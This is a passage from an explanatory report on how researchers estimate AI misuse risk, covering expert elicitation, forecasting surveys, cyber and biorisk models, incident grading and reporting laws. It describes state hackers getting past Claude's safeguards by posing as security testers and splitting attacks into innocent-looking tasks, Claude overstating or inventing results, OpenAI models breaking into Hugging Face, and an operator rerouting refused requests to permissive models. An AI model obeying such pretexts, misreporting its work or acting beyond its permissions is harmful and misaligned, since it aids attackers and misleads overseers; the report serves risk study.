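2. The organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
3. The experts answer again and change their numbers if someone else's reasons persuade them.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the organisers combine the final answers, usually as an average or a median.

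Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and exchanging reasons exposes misunderstandings, such as two people using different definitions. But the procedure doesn't test whether anyone is good at estimating, so a panel can agree on a wrong answer.

The mathematician Roger Cooke added such a test in his "classical model". Experts answer the questions of interest and also a set of test questions from the same field, whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that they believe the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers create four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers fall in the bottom interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the top one.

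An expert's weight depends on calibration (*C*) and informativeness (*I*):

*Weight = C × I, or zero if C is below a chosen cut-off*

*C = the probability that χ²₃ exceeds 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)*

*I = the average, over all questions, of Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ rᵢ)*

*N* is the number of test questions, *pᵢ* is the share of answers that should fall in interval *i*, and *sᵢ* is the share that actually falls there. *χ²₃* is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, so *C* is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly by bad luck. *rᵢ* is the share of the question's plausible range that interval *i* covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 has an informativeness score of about 1.15, while one who answers 10, 50 and 90 has a score of about 0.04.

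Suppose three experts answer 20 test questions. A perfect spread would be 1, 9, 9 and 1.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Informativeness | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 0.8 | 86% |
| Ben | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 2% |
| Carla | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 12% |

For Ana, the sum in the calibration formula is about 0.044. Multiplying it by 40 gives 1.78, which a chi-squared variable exceeds about 62% of the time. Ben gives the narrowest ranges, but eight of the 20 answers fall outside them, so he has almost no influence. Carla's ranges contain every answer but are so wide that they give little information.

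If Ana then put the yearly chance of some disaster at 0.1%, Ben at 5% and Carla at 1%, the simple average would be about 2% and the weighted average about 0.3%.

### What 272 experts predicted

The largest recent comparison of AI risks used Delphi without test questions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated 24 risks, but estimated severity only for those they said they knew about. For each of those, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and again assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

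"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harm on a similar scale that is hard to measure, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts claiming knowledge of it | 84 | 93 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030, current practices | 21.0% (95% interval 15.1% to 27.5%) | More than 5% |
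| Chance with pragmatic efforts | 12% | 5% to 10% |
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | No more than 3.44 |
| Experts naming it among their three main worries | 26.8% | No more than 21.6% |

The limits for fraud come from the range that Saeri and colleagues report for all 24 risks and from fraud's absence from the top five. The experts thought that, with pragmatic efforts, weapons and hacking would be more likely than fraud to cause a catastrophe, though the difference could be as small as two percentage points.

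The table is a poor guide to whether a virus made by a novice deserves more testing than romance scams. Its "Weapons and cyberattacks" category combines hacking, which already causes large losses, with autonomous, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An expert who thinks a biological attack is almost impossible could still give the category a high figure.

The definition of catastrophe also treats a loss of $100 billion as equal to a million deaths. This implies a value of $100,000 per life, while US government agencies commonly use a value above $10 million. Fraud can therefore reach the top level with much less damage than a pandemic.

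Experts who agreed about the future might still have answered differently. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published the question, which asks how likely each level of harm is "to occur" over five years. If AI added $20 billion to fraud every year, an expert who added up the five years would call the result catastrophic, but one who looked at each year separately would not.

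Average severity can also give the same score to risks with very different expected losses. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that this measure is the average of the level numbers, weighted by their probabilities. A risk certain to reach level 3 scores 3.0, and so does one with an even chance of level 1 or level 5. But level 3 means a loss of at most $100 million, while an even chance of level 5 means an expected loss of at least $50 billion, which is at least 500 times as much. The average is therefore unsuitable for deciding where testing would prevent the most harm.

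### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

A narrower question makes the answers easier to interpret. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people would be. The median expert put the chance of one in 2028 at 0.3%. Participants then considered 13 possible advances in AI. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted safeguards, including compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

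One of these forecasts proved wrong within months. Most participants thought no model would match the top virologists until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, OpenAI's o3 matched them in April 2025. The institute thought models had probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

In a second check, the Active Site trial, forecasters made the opposite mistake. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people, including 30 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, to predict the trial's results. The median superforecaster expected 16% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, and the median virologist expected 40%, but only 5.2% did. The size of the virologists' error is uncertain because there were only 17 of them, but their knowledge of laboratory work evidently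 did not make them good at predicting how beginners would do.

Experts thus underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how well people using it would do in a laboratory. Adjusting the laboratory forecasts on the assumption that experts always underestimate AI would have made those forecasts less accurate.

The results of the two surveys are also hard to reconcile. When Parry and colleagues ran their survey, o3 had already met the condition that was supposed to raise the yearly risk to 1.5%. Their panel still gave a median of 0.3% for 2028, even though its definition was slightly broader and included epidemics that cause $1 trillion in damage. Differences between the panels may explain part of the gap. People may also exaggerate the importance of an event when asked to imagine it, or may decide after a model passes a test that the test meant less than they had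 thought. Whatever the reason, a company should hesitate to multiply its risk estimate by five when a model passes the virology test.

Parry and colleagues used a method close to Cooke's when they ranked their forecasters on 12 questions with known answers. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Their median estimate for a large outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters. That difference is much smaller than the disagreement among individual forecasters. The middle half of all estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

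Some forecasts from this survey can still be tested. After learning the 2025 result, the median participant expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models.

### Building an estimate from steps

Instead of asking for the probability of a whole disaster, researchers can ask about its parts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Their method has six steps:

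1. Choose scenarios, such as a criminal gang holding a small company's data to ransom.
2. Describe each scenario by the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Divide the attack itself into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods.
3. Estimate every number for a world with little or no AI, from incident records, case studies and expert review.
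4. Choose tests of AI that bear on those numbers. Murray and colleagues used Cybench and BountyBench, two collections of hacking tasks.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Draw a value at random from each expert's range for every number, multiply the values, and repeat many times to get a range for the total damage.

A simplified example shows how experts can turn a test score into an estimated loss. Suppose 100 gangs each attack ten companies a year, and a successful attack costs $200,000. An attack has four stages with success rates of 50%, 60%, 40% and 50%, so 6% of attacks succeed and the yearly loss is $12 million. Experts judge that a model with a certain score would raise the first stage to 70% and the third to 50%, and would let each gang attack 12 companies a year. Then 10.5% of attacks would succeed, and the yearly loss would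 roughly double to $25 million, even though no single input doubled.

Murray and colleagues found that the leading AI systems of the time increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. AI did not consistently favour either skilled or unskilled attackers, and each of the four main numbers contributed to the increase in some scenarios. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

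Estimating so many numbers takes a lot of expert time. Nine cybersecurity specialists completed a two-round Delphi study for a single scenario. Murray and colleagues therefore also had language models act as experts, and one human specialist checked the models' estimates for implausible values.

The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts. Their estimates differed more on quantities such as the number of attackers, often implying much less help from AI, and the gap grew as the hacking tasks became harder. They also gave narrower ranges than people did, especially for very capable AI. Agreement on probabilities is weak evidence of accuracy, since nobody knows the right answers and the models were probably trained on much of what human experts have read. The narrow ranges are a greater concern, because we have the least evidence about powerful future models.

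Hacking benchmarks go out of date just as biology ones do. By mid-2026 leading models solved about 93% of Cybench.

GovAI has published a similar model for biology. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. A summary on GovAI's website, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 added deaths. Dividing the added deaths by the added chance works out to about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic for the first set of figures and about two million for the summary's. Subject experts and forecasters who reviewed the work arrived at similar medians, with high uncertainty.

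### One method applied to hacking and biology

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to use this kind of model to set common danger thresholds for all AI companies, each of which currently writes its own. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached that company's High threshold for hacking, which triggered extra safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was better at hacking but triggered no formal threshold, because Anthropic had none for hacking. Anthropic restricted access to the model anyway.

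For hacking, Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold based on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. A model would need extra safeguards once it completed the whole attack within a fixed computing budget at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model had managed this before 2026. GPT-5.5 then did it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

A single completed attack would meet the proposal's threshold, because the lower end of the chosen confidence interval is above zero whenever there is at least one success. The interval is meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, but it doesn't. The rule may still be sensible, though it is stricter than it appears.

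Anterola and colleagues also estimated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would cost about $68 billion a year. As in the forecasting formula for net-new harms, they multiplied the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage, then subtracted the damage expected without AI. To bring the cost below $1 billion, a benchmark they took from California's law on catastrophic AI risk, safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what open public access would give them.

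The $68 billion total rests largely on judgement. Its baseline is Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion in damage a year, and Anterola and colleagues chose the other main inputs themselves. About 73% of the total comes from phishing and other simple attacks, where AI also helps defenders. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of that part, the total would fall to about $31 billion. The conclusion that unrestricted access would cost more than $1 billion a year would still hold, and it would also hold if the baseline were $100 billion.

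The same method failed in biology. Anterola and colleagues divided a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and avoiding detection. If every stage is necessary, AI's help with planning makes little difference as long as the physical stages remain very difficult.

Some stages offer alternatives, however, and an attacker needs only one to work. With independent routes, the chance of passing the stage is:

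*p = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …*

If an attack can get through a stage by two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19%. A model that includes only one route would underestimate that chance by almost half, and would underestimate the chance of the whole attack succeeding by more if it has several such stages.

The researchers described this structure but could not fill it in. They found no biological test that covered the whole attack, that several groups had validated, and that still had room for higher scores. Nor had anyone published expert estimates for each stage that several companies accepted. The researchers described what a numerical threshold would require but did not set one. Experts would estimate AI's effect on the difficult physical stages, a computer would combine the estimates, and the threshold would be crossed if the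 90th percentile of the results showed, for example, a doubled chance of success.

A rule like that depends on how accurately experts report their uncertainty. Suppose two panels both think AI most likely makes success 1.3 times as likely. If one panel's 90th percentile is 1.2 times that estimate, or 1.56, the company doesn't have to do anything. If the other's is twice the estimate, or 2.6, the company must add safeguards. Overconfident experts would therefore make a model look safer, and simulated experts could too, because their ranges are narrow.

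Anterola and colleagues consider the two fields different in kind, not just in degree. Researchers can correct a wrong estimate about hacking against incident records, but there have been effectively no attempts at a sophisticated biological attack, so nobody has observed the chance of success or the damage. The contrast is real for individual stages of an attack, such as how often phishing works, but weaker for total harm. An extra $68 billion is about 14% of a $500 billion baseline, too small a rise to stand out from ordinary yearly changes in reported losses.

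### When there are no test questions

Cooke's method works best when the test questions resemble the question of interest. A volcanologist, for example, can answer questions about past eruptions before estimating the next one. No novice has caused a pandemic with AI, so experts estimating that risk cannot be tested on similar past cases.

Experts can be tested on questions about related subjects, but skill at those questions may not carry over. The virologists in the survey by Parry and colleagues would probably do well on questions about viruses, yet their estimates about novices were the least accurate. Superforecasters' estimates for the trial were more accurate, but they may still be wrong about terrorists, whose motives and persistence the trial did not measure.

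Twenty questions are also a weak test of how well an expert estimates very small probabilities. Suppose an expert gives a one-in-1,000 chance to events that really have a one-in-100 chance. If the organisers test the expert on 20 such events, there is an 82% chance that none of them happens, in which case the expert will look well calibrated. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about forecasters who exaggerate rare dangers.

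Test questions are more useful for the parts of an estimate than for the whole. Researchers could score experts' predictions of how many novices will finish a laboratory task, when a model will reach a given result, or how often people get past a supplier's checks. They could then give each expert more weight on the stages that person predicted well. A virologist who misjudges beginners might still be the best judge of which errors ruin an experiment. This weighting would improve the estimated chance of success. It would do much less to improve estimates of how many people will try, because there are no known attempts by novices using AI to check those predictions against.

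Saeri and colleagues have created some test questions of their own, because their forecast period ends in September 2030 and a researcher could then check how many of the 24 risks had led to a catastrophe. Experts gave at least 18 of the risks a 10% or higher probability of doing so under current practices. If the risks were independent, that would imply at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes, but Saeri and colleagues warn against that conclusion because they did not assess the joint probability and catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Deaths and financial losses would be fairly easy to check, unlike "global loss of privacy".

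### How many independent opinions?

A panel of 84 sounds more reliable than a panel of nine, but only if its members make different mistakes. When their errors are correlated, the equivalent number of independent experts is:

*Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

If the errors of 84 experts have an average correlation of 0.3, their combined estimate is about as informative as that of three experts whose errors are independent. Adding a thousand more experts would barely improve it. Nobody knows the true correlation, but people who study AI risk read the same company reports and benchmark results, and a Delphi study shows them one another's reasons, so they may make the same errors. The interval of 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks reflects chance differences between experts, not errors they all share.

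Studies that appear to support one another can also share authors and sources. Luca Righetti co-wrote both the biological forecasts of 2025 and the $500 billion estimate of cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues used that estimate. For their example of a network attack, they took the stage probabilities from a ransomware model by SaferAI, the group that built the nine cyber models. Malcolm Murray, who led the work on those nine models, is also a contributing author of the 272-expert study, and many of that study's authors served on its panel. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field and does not make the estimates wrong, but similar figures from two of these studies are weaker confirmation than they seem.

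The estimates also depend on who agrees to take part. Of the 826 invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. Other participants put themselves forward. People who think AI risk is exaggerated may be less willing to spend three rounds estimating it. Experts judged severity only for risks in their own areas, which they may have chosen to study because they were worried. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than superforecasters do.

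An average can conceal disagreement among experts. If a quarter of them thought a catastrophe had a 60% chance and the rest said 8%, the mean would be 21% and the median 8%. Saeri and colleagues report means, and they found that experts disagreed most about the likelihood of catastrophe. Williams and colleagues report medians, which a few very high estimates hardly affect. This difference is one reason not to compare the 21% directly with the 0.3% a year for an epidemic (about 1.5% over five years). Another is that the two figures describe different events.

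In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the range of forecasts became much narrower after the trial. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of a large outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. But they had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts at the same time, so the narrowing could reflect new evidence, a wish to conform, or both.

### Stated guesses and unstated ones

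Defenders of elicitation reply that a decision made without numbers still depends on guesses. A company that tests for biological weapons but not for romance scams has judged their relative importance, even if nobody wrote the judgement down. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes this position on an earlier forecasting tournament. It acknowledges that superforecasters and subject experts disagreed substantially, but considers their forecasts the best anyone could feasibly produce and puts the burden of proof on those who would start from something else.

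Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two experts who both call a danger "serious" may not notice that one expects ten attempts a year and the other expects 1,000. Once they share those numbers, they can discuss who would make the attempts and why. Readers can see the errors and weak assumptions in Anterola and colleagues' work only because its formulas and inputs were published.

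This is a good argument for eliciting numbers but a weaker one for acting on them. Stating a guess can be better than leaving it unstated, but it also makes the guess easier to repeat without its uncertainty. People are more likely to repeat "experts say 21%" than an explanation of what the category includes. A company could also choose the panel or the average that suits it. Publishing the whole spread of answers, the reasons for them and how participants were chosen would make this harder.

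The spread also limits which decisions the estimates can support. The middle half of the first forecasts collected by Parry and colleagues runs from 0.005% to 1% a year. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that implies between five and 1,000 expected deaths a year, or $50 million to $10 billion at $10 million per life. People reported $893 million in AI-related losses to the FBI in 2025, which falls within that range, so the forecasts cannot show which danger is larger, even before epidemics unrelated to AI are subtracted.

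The forecasts are more helpful in deciding whether to run one more trial. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. If the resulting safeguards cost little, a similar trial would pay for itself by reducing the yearly risk by about 4% at the low end of the range, or by 0.02% at the high end. Anyone who accepted a figure in that range could reasonably support the trial. However, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance at or below 0.005%. If the chance were a tenth of that, the trial would have to reduce the risk by 38% to pay for itself, and the money might do more good in a study of fraud.

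## What the first documented incidents change

Forecasters have no AI-assisted epidemic to check their estimates against. A real incident would help, but to measure a harm, researchers need to know more than that an offender used AI. They also have to agree on what counts as an event, know who was looking for such events and for how long, and have some idea of what the offender could have done without AI.

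### Four grades of incident

| Grade | What happened | What investigators have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Someone tried to cause harm with AI's help and failed | The person's intent |
| Near miss | Serious harm would have followed if one more safeguard had failed | How close the event came, and what stopped it |
| Success with unclear AI contribution | Harm occurred, and the offender used AI | The damage, and the offender's use of AI |
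| Success that AI made possible | Harm occurred, and this offender could not have caused it without AI | What the offender could do before |

The weapons group in northern Yemen made an attempt when it test-fired its rocket. OpenAI's models did some harm by breaking into Hugging Face, but the break-in was also a near miss for any worse harm they could have done there. By definition, a net-new harm has occurred only when AI made a success possible, and investigators can rarely prove that it did.

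### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and spent the next ten days banning accounts and warning victims. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) confirms a few successful intrusions.

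The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also divided the work into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, according to Anthropic. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on getting into a system, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

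Some security specialists complained that they could not check Anthropic's account. Companies that describe an attack usually publish technical traces, such as web addresses, so that others can search their own networks for them. Anthropic published none, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. His employer published such models, so he also had an interest. The Stack noted that the security firm Volexity had described another suspected Chinese group a month earlier and had included technical traces. Volexity was highly confident that the group used language models, partly because some of its decisions made no sense. Volexity's findings support the claim that such hackers were using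 AI, but not the figure of 80% to 90%.

Other experts accepted that the campaign had happened but questioned how independently the AI had acted. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, thought existing automation could have been similarly efficient, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought many details were plausible but the account was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves "trivial" but was worried by how much of the coordination the AI had done.

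Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work would not measure uplift. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, each could do the work of five to ten people. But hackers already had automated tools before Claude. Suppose those tools could have done 60% of the work, leaving 40% for people. AI would then have multiplied each person's output by two to four, not five to ten. A well-funded state group could also have hired more hackers. The campaign is therefore best classed as a success with an unclear AI contribution.

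In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that the method could spread rapidly, because the hackers had mostly used freely available tools, and that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out such attacks. By September 2026 it had found the method in every class of attacker it investigated. In one criminal case, AI agents did nearly all the work of taking login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, though people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

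Anthropic's finding shows that spies, criminals and activists can all work this way, but not how many do, because one offender in each class would be enough to make it true. The finding also has support from Google, which reported in November 2026 that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous groups of AI agents. Whether the first campaign was 50% or 90% automated now matters less.

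### Five cases in biology

The five biology cases of September 2026 provide much weaker evidence of harm. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. Two of the cases are the chikungunya and orthopoxvirus grant applications. In a third, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu over several weeks. The other two involve research on venoms and toxins, which can lead to medicines or poisons.

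Anthropic gave a clear estimate of uplift only for the bird flu case. Its filters had confined the researcher to its weakest models, whose help it judged to be limited and mainly clerical. Claude's one-hour draft probably saved the orthopoxvirus applicant a lot of writing time, but that doesn't show that the laboratory work went faster or that the plan was good.

Anthropic doesn't assert that any of these working scientists meant harm. It takes the cases as evidence that people linked to hostile states do risky research and routinely evade its controls, not as evidence of an imminent AI-driven threat. Without evidence of intent, the cases don't even qualify as attempts.

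Some readers made stronger claims than Anthropic did. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, told The New York Times that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* described the scientists as using AI "to create potential biological weapons".

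Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious. He told the physician and journalist Céline Gounder that nobody could tell from these cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The pathogens already cause disease in various parts of the world, and the American military also pays for research on infectious diseases. To judge a project, Koblentz would want to know about the scientists' publications, their funding, and other evidence that the country had a weapons programme. Using false accounts could be a sign of secrecy, but scientists in a blocked country might also use them to get the same tools as their foreign colleagues. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, also quotes an anonymous biosecurity expert who considered the cases compatible with legitimate research.

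Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better than Weber's, though Weber may have drawn on information that Anthropic didn't publish. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders can't look for the background that Koblentz would want.

The cases also provide little evidence about the danger that most worries other experts. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security specialists, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or would within two to three years. Their chief concern was that AI would help less-skilled groups and states. The cases are a poor test of that because they involve scientists who already work with viruses.

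### Estimating a rate from one event or none

Suppose that events of some kind happen independently, at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is:

*P(no events) = e^(−rT)*

This chance falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. After *T* years without an event, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is therefore about 3/*T*.

After one event, the usual 95% interval for the event rate runs from about 0.025/*T* to 5.6/*T*. If the true rate were at the bottom of that interval, the chance of seeing one or more events would be 2.5%, and if it were at the top, the chance of seeing one or none would also be 2.5%.

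By December 2026, people had been able to use ChatGPT for four years. Over a period of that length, the formulas give:

| Events in four years | Rates compatible with the record | In words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.75 a year | From never to three every four years |
| One | 0.006 to 1.4 a year | From once in about 160 years to seven every five years |

A single event shows that the harm is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often the harm occurs, because the highest rate compatible with one event is 220 times the lowest.

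We can learn even less from four years without an event. In the forecasting surveys, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused epidemic was 0.3% a year. It would take 1,000 years without such an epidemic to bring the upper bound down to that level, so nobody can confirm or refute the forecast by waiting.

A first incident should still change an evaluator's mind more than a period without incidents does. Suppose the true rate is either one incident in 1,000 years or one in ten. Four years without an incident are only 1.5 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one, but exactly one incident in four years is 67 times as likely at the higher rate. An evaluator who had considered both rates plausible should strongly favour the higher one after that incident.

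These formulas assume that the rate stays the same, which is unrealistic when AI is improving quickly. In November 2025, a statistician could have counted the espionage case Anthropic found as one largely automated campaign in three years, which gives a range of 0.008 to 1.9 campaigns a year. Over the next nine months, Anthropic found at least three more campaigns that used the same method, a rate of about four a year. The three-year count was a poor guide to those months because it included years before hackers had capable AI agents.

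The formulas also assume that somebody notices every event. If observers notice only one in ten, the true rates are ten times those in the table. The formulas don't apply to the five biology cases, because Anthropic chose them as illustrations and did not publish a full count.

### New categories and new tests

Incidents can change what companies look for even when they are little guide to how often the misuse happens. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its filters for hacking and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks early. In September 2026 it reported on conventional weapons as a new category of misuse, much as the FBI had added a section on AI to its crime statistics that April. Anthropic also launched filters for requests about powerful explosives and weapons development.

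Along with the weapons cases, Anthropic announced new evaluations of how well models can locate people from fragments of information and do engineering tasks such as designing a drone to hit a moving target. Models are improving steadily at both. These tests appeared alongside evidence of real misuse, whereas in biology developers were running tests years before anyone published a case of misuse.

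The biology cases also revealed a gap in Anthropic's defences. Anthropic designed its filters to keep novices from making known, potentially catastrophic weapons. The venom and toxin researchers were experts working on new compounds, so the filters let most of their requests through by design. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably distinguish a medical project from a harmful one. It now thinks it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for users it has vetted.

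The cases give evaluators a reason to study what AI adds to the work of trained biologists. Testers have focused on novices partly because a novice with a weapon would be a clear example of a net-new harm. But the people Anthropic found were scientists with laboratories, a group that published laboratory trials have not yet covered.

### When the first incident could be the catastrophe

Waiting for a first incident works when each incident is small. Suppose a new kind of theft would cause $1 billion of damage in 1,000 thefts of $1 million. A company that acts after the tenth theft can still prevent 99% of the damage. If the same $1 billion comes from a single disaster, acting afterwards prevents none of it. The damage from a pandemic could be thousands of times larger and no easier to reverse.

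Near misses can provide some of the evidence without the disaster. Suppose an attacker has to get past several safeguards, and the last one stops nine out of ten attackers who reach it. The first attacker to get that far then has a 90% chance of failing, which would give everyone a warning. If the last safeguard stops only half of them, the chance of a warning before the first disaster is 50%.

Near misses also make it easier to estimate the rate of disasters, because there are more of them. Suppose investigators recorded nine attacks in four years that only the last safeguard stopped. By the same method as before, the rate of near misses is probably between 1.0 and 4.3 a year. If the safeguard fails one time in ten, there should be one disaster for every nine near misses, or between 0.11 and 0.47 disasters a year. That range is far narrower than the one from a single disaster, and investigators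 can calculate it before any disaster happens.

The calculation depends on knowing how often the safeguard fails. If the failure rate could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, the range widens to between 0.01 and 0.47 disasters a year. Experiments can narrow the uncertainty about the failure rate. Developers can hire people to attack a filter, and researchers can measure how often volunteers fail at a laboratory step. Researchers could then use near misses to estimate how many people try, which no experiment can show.

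Someone still has to recognise a near miss. Anthropic's filter blocked the chikungunya requests, which could count as a success or as a warning. But the platform's operator got around the ban and changed the service to send sensitive requests to more permissive models. Gounder noted that Anthropic didn't reveal which other company's model received the refused requests, or whether it answered them. A near miss for one developer could therefore be followed by an undetected failure at another, and they would find out only by comparing records.

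### What developers have to report

California's law on advanced AI (SB 53) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma because it produces evidence that later policies can use. The state passed the law before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, so neither of Anthropic's cases prompted it.

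New York and Illinois have also enacted incident reporting requirements, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026).

California's definition leaves out many near misses. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists four kinds of critical incident:

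- Someone gains access to a model's parameters, or steals or alters them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category covers an event in which nobody has yet come to harm. The threshold for catastrophe is also high, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Neither the espionage campaign nor the biology cases clearly meets any of these definitions, so the public may know about them only because Anthropic chose to publish them. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for doing so but called it "bad news" that such efforts were voluntary.

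The Hugging Face break-in tested SB 53, California's first AI safety law, in the law's first year. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A near miss thus changed a company's public position even though the law did not require anyone to report it.

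Lower thresholds would bring in more near misses, but also more trivial events for officials to sort through. Developers might also record fewer problems if each one could lead to bad publicity or a lawsuit. California offers some protection, since the yearly figures it publishes will be anonymous and aggregated, according to McGuireWoods (2025). That may encourage honest reporting, but a single total would not distinguish reports of deceptive models from reports of deaths. Researchers would need separate counts for each grade of incident and the number of developers reporting.

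The first of these yearly reports is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If it covers one year and lists no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as three a year, even if developers reported everything the law requires.

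## Whether evaluators favour the measurable or the speculative

California's yearly count will include only events that meet the law's definitions. People who rely on such a count can make the mistake of continuing to look where counting is easy, or of deciding that whatever the count leaves out doesn't matter.

### Two errors and their opposite

The first error is to search where looking is easiest. It takes its name from an old joke about a drunk man who drops his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan called this habit "the principle of the drunkard's search", and later writers called it the streetlight effect.

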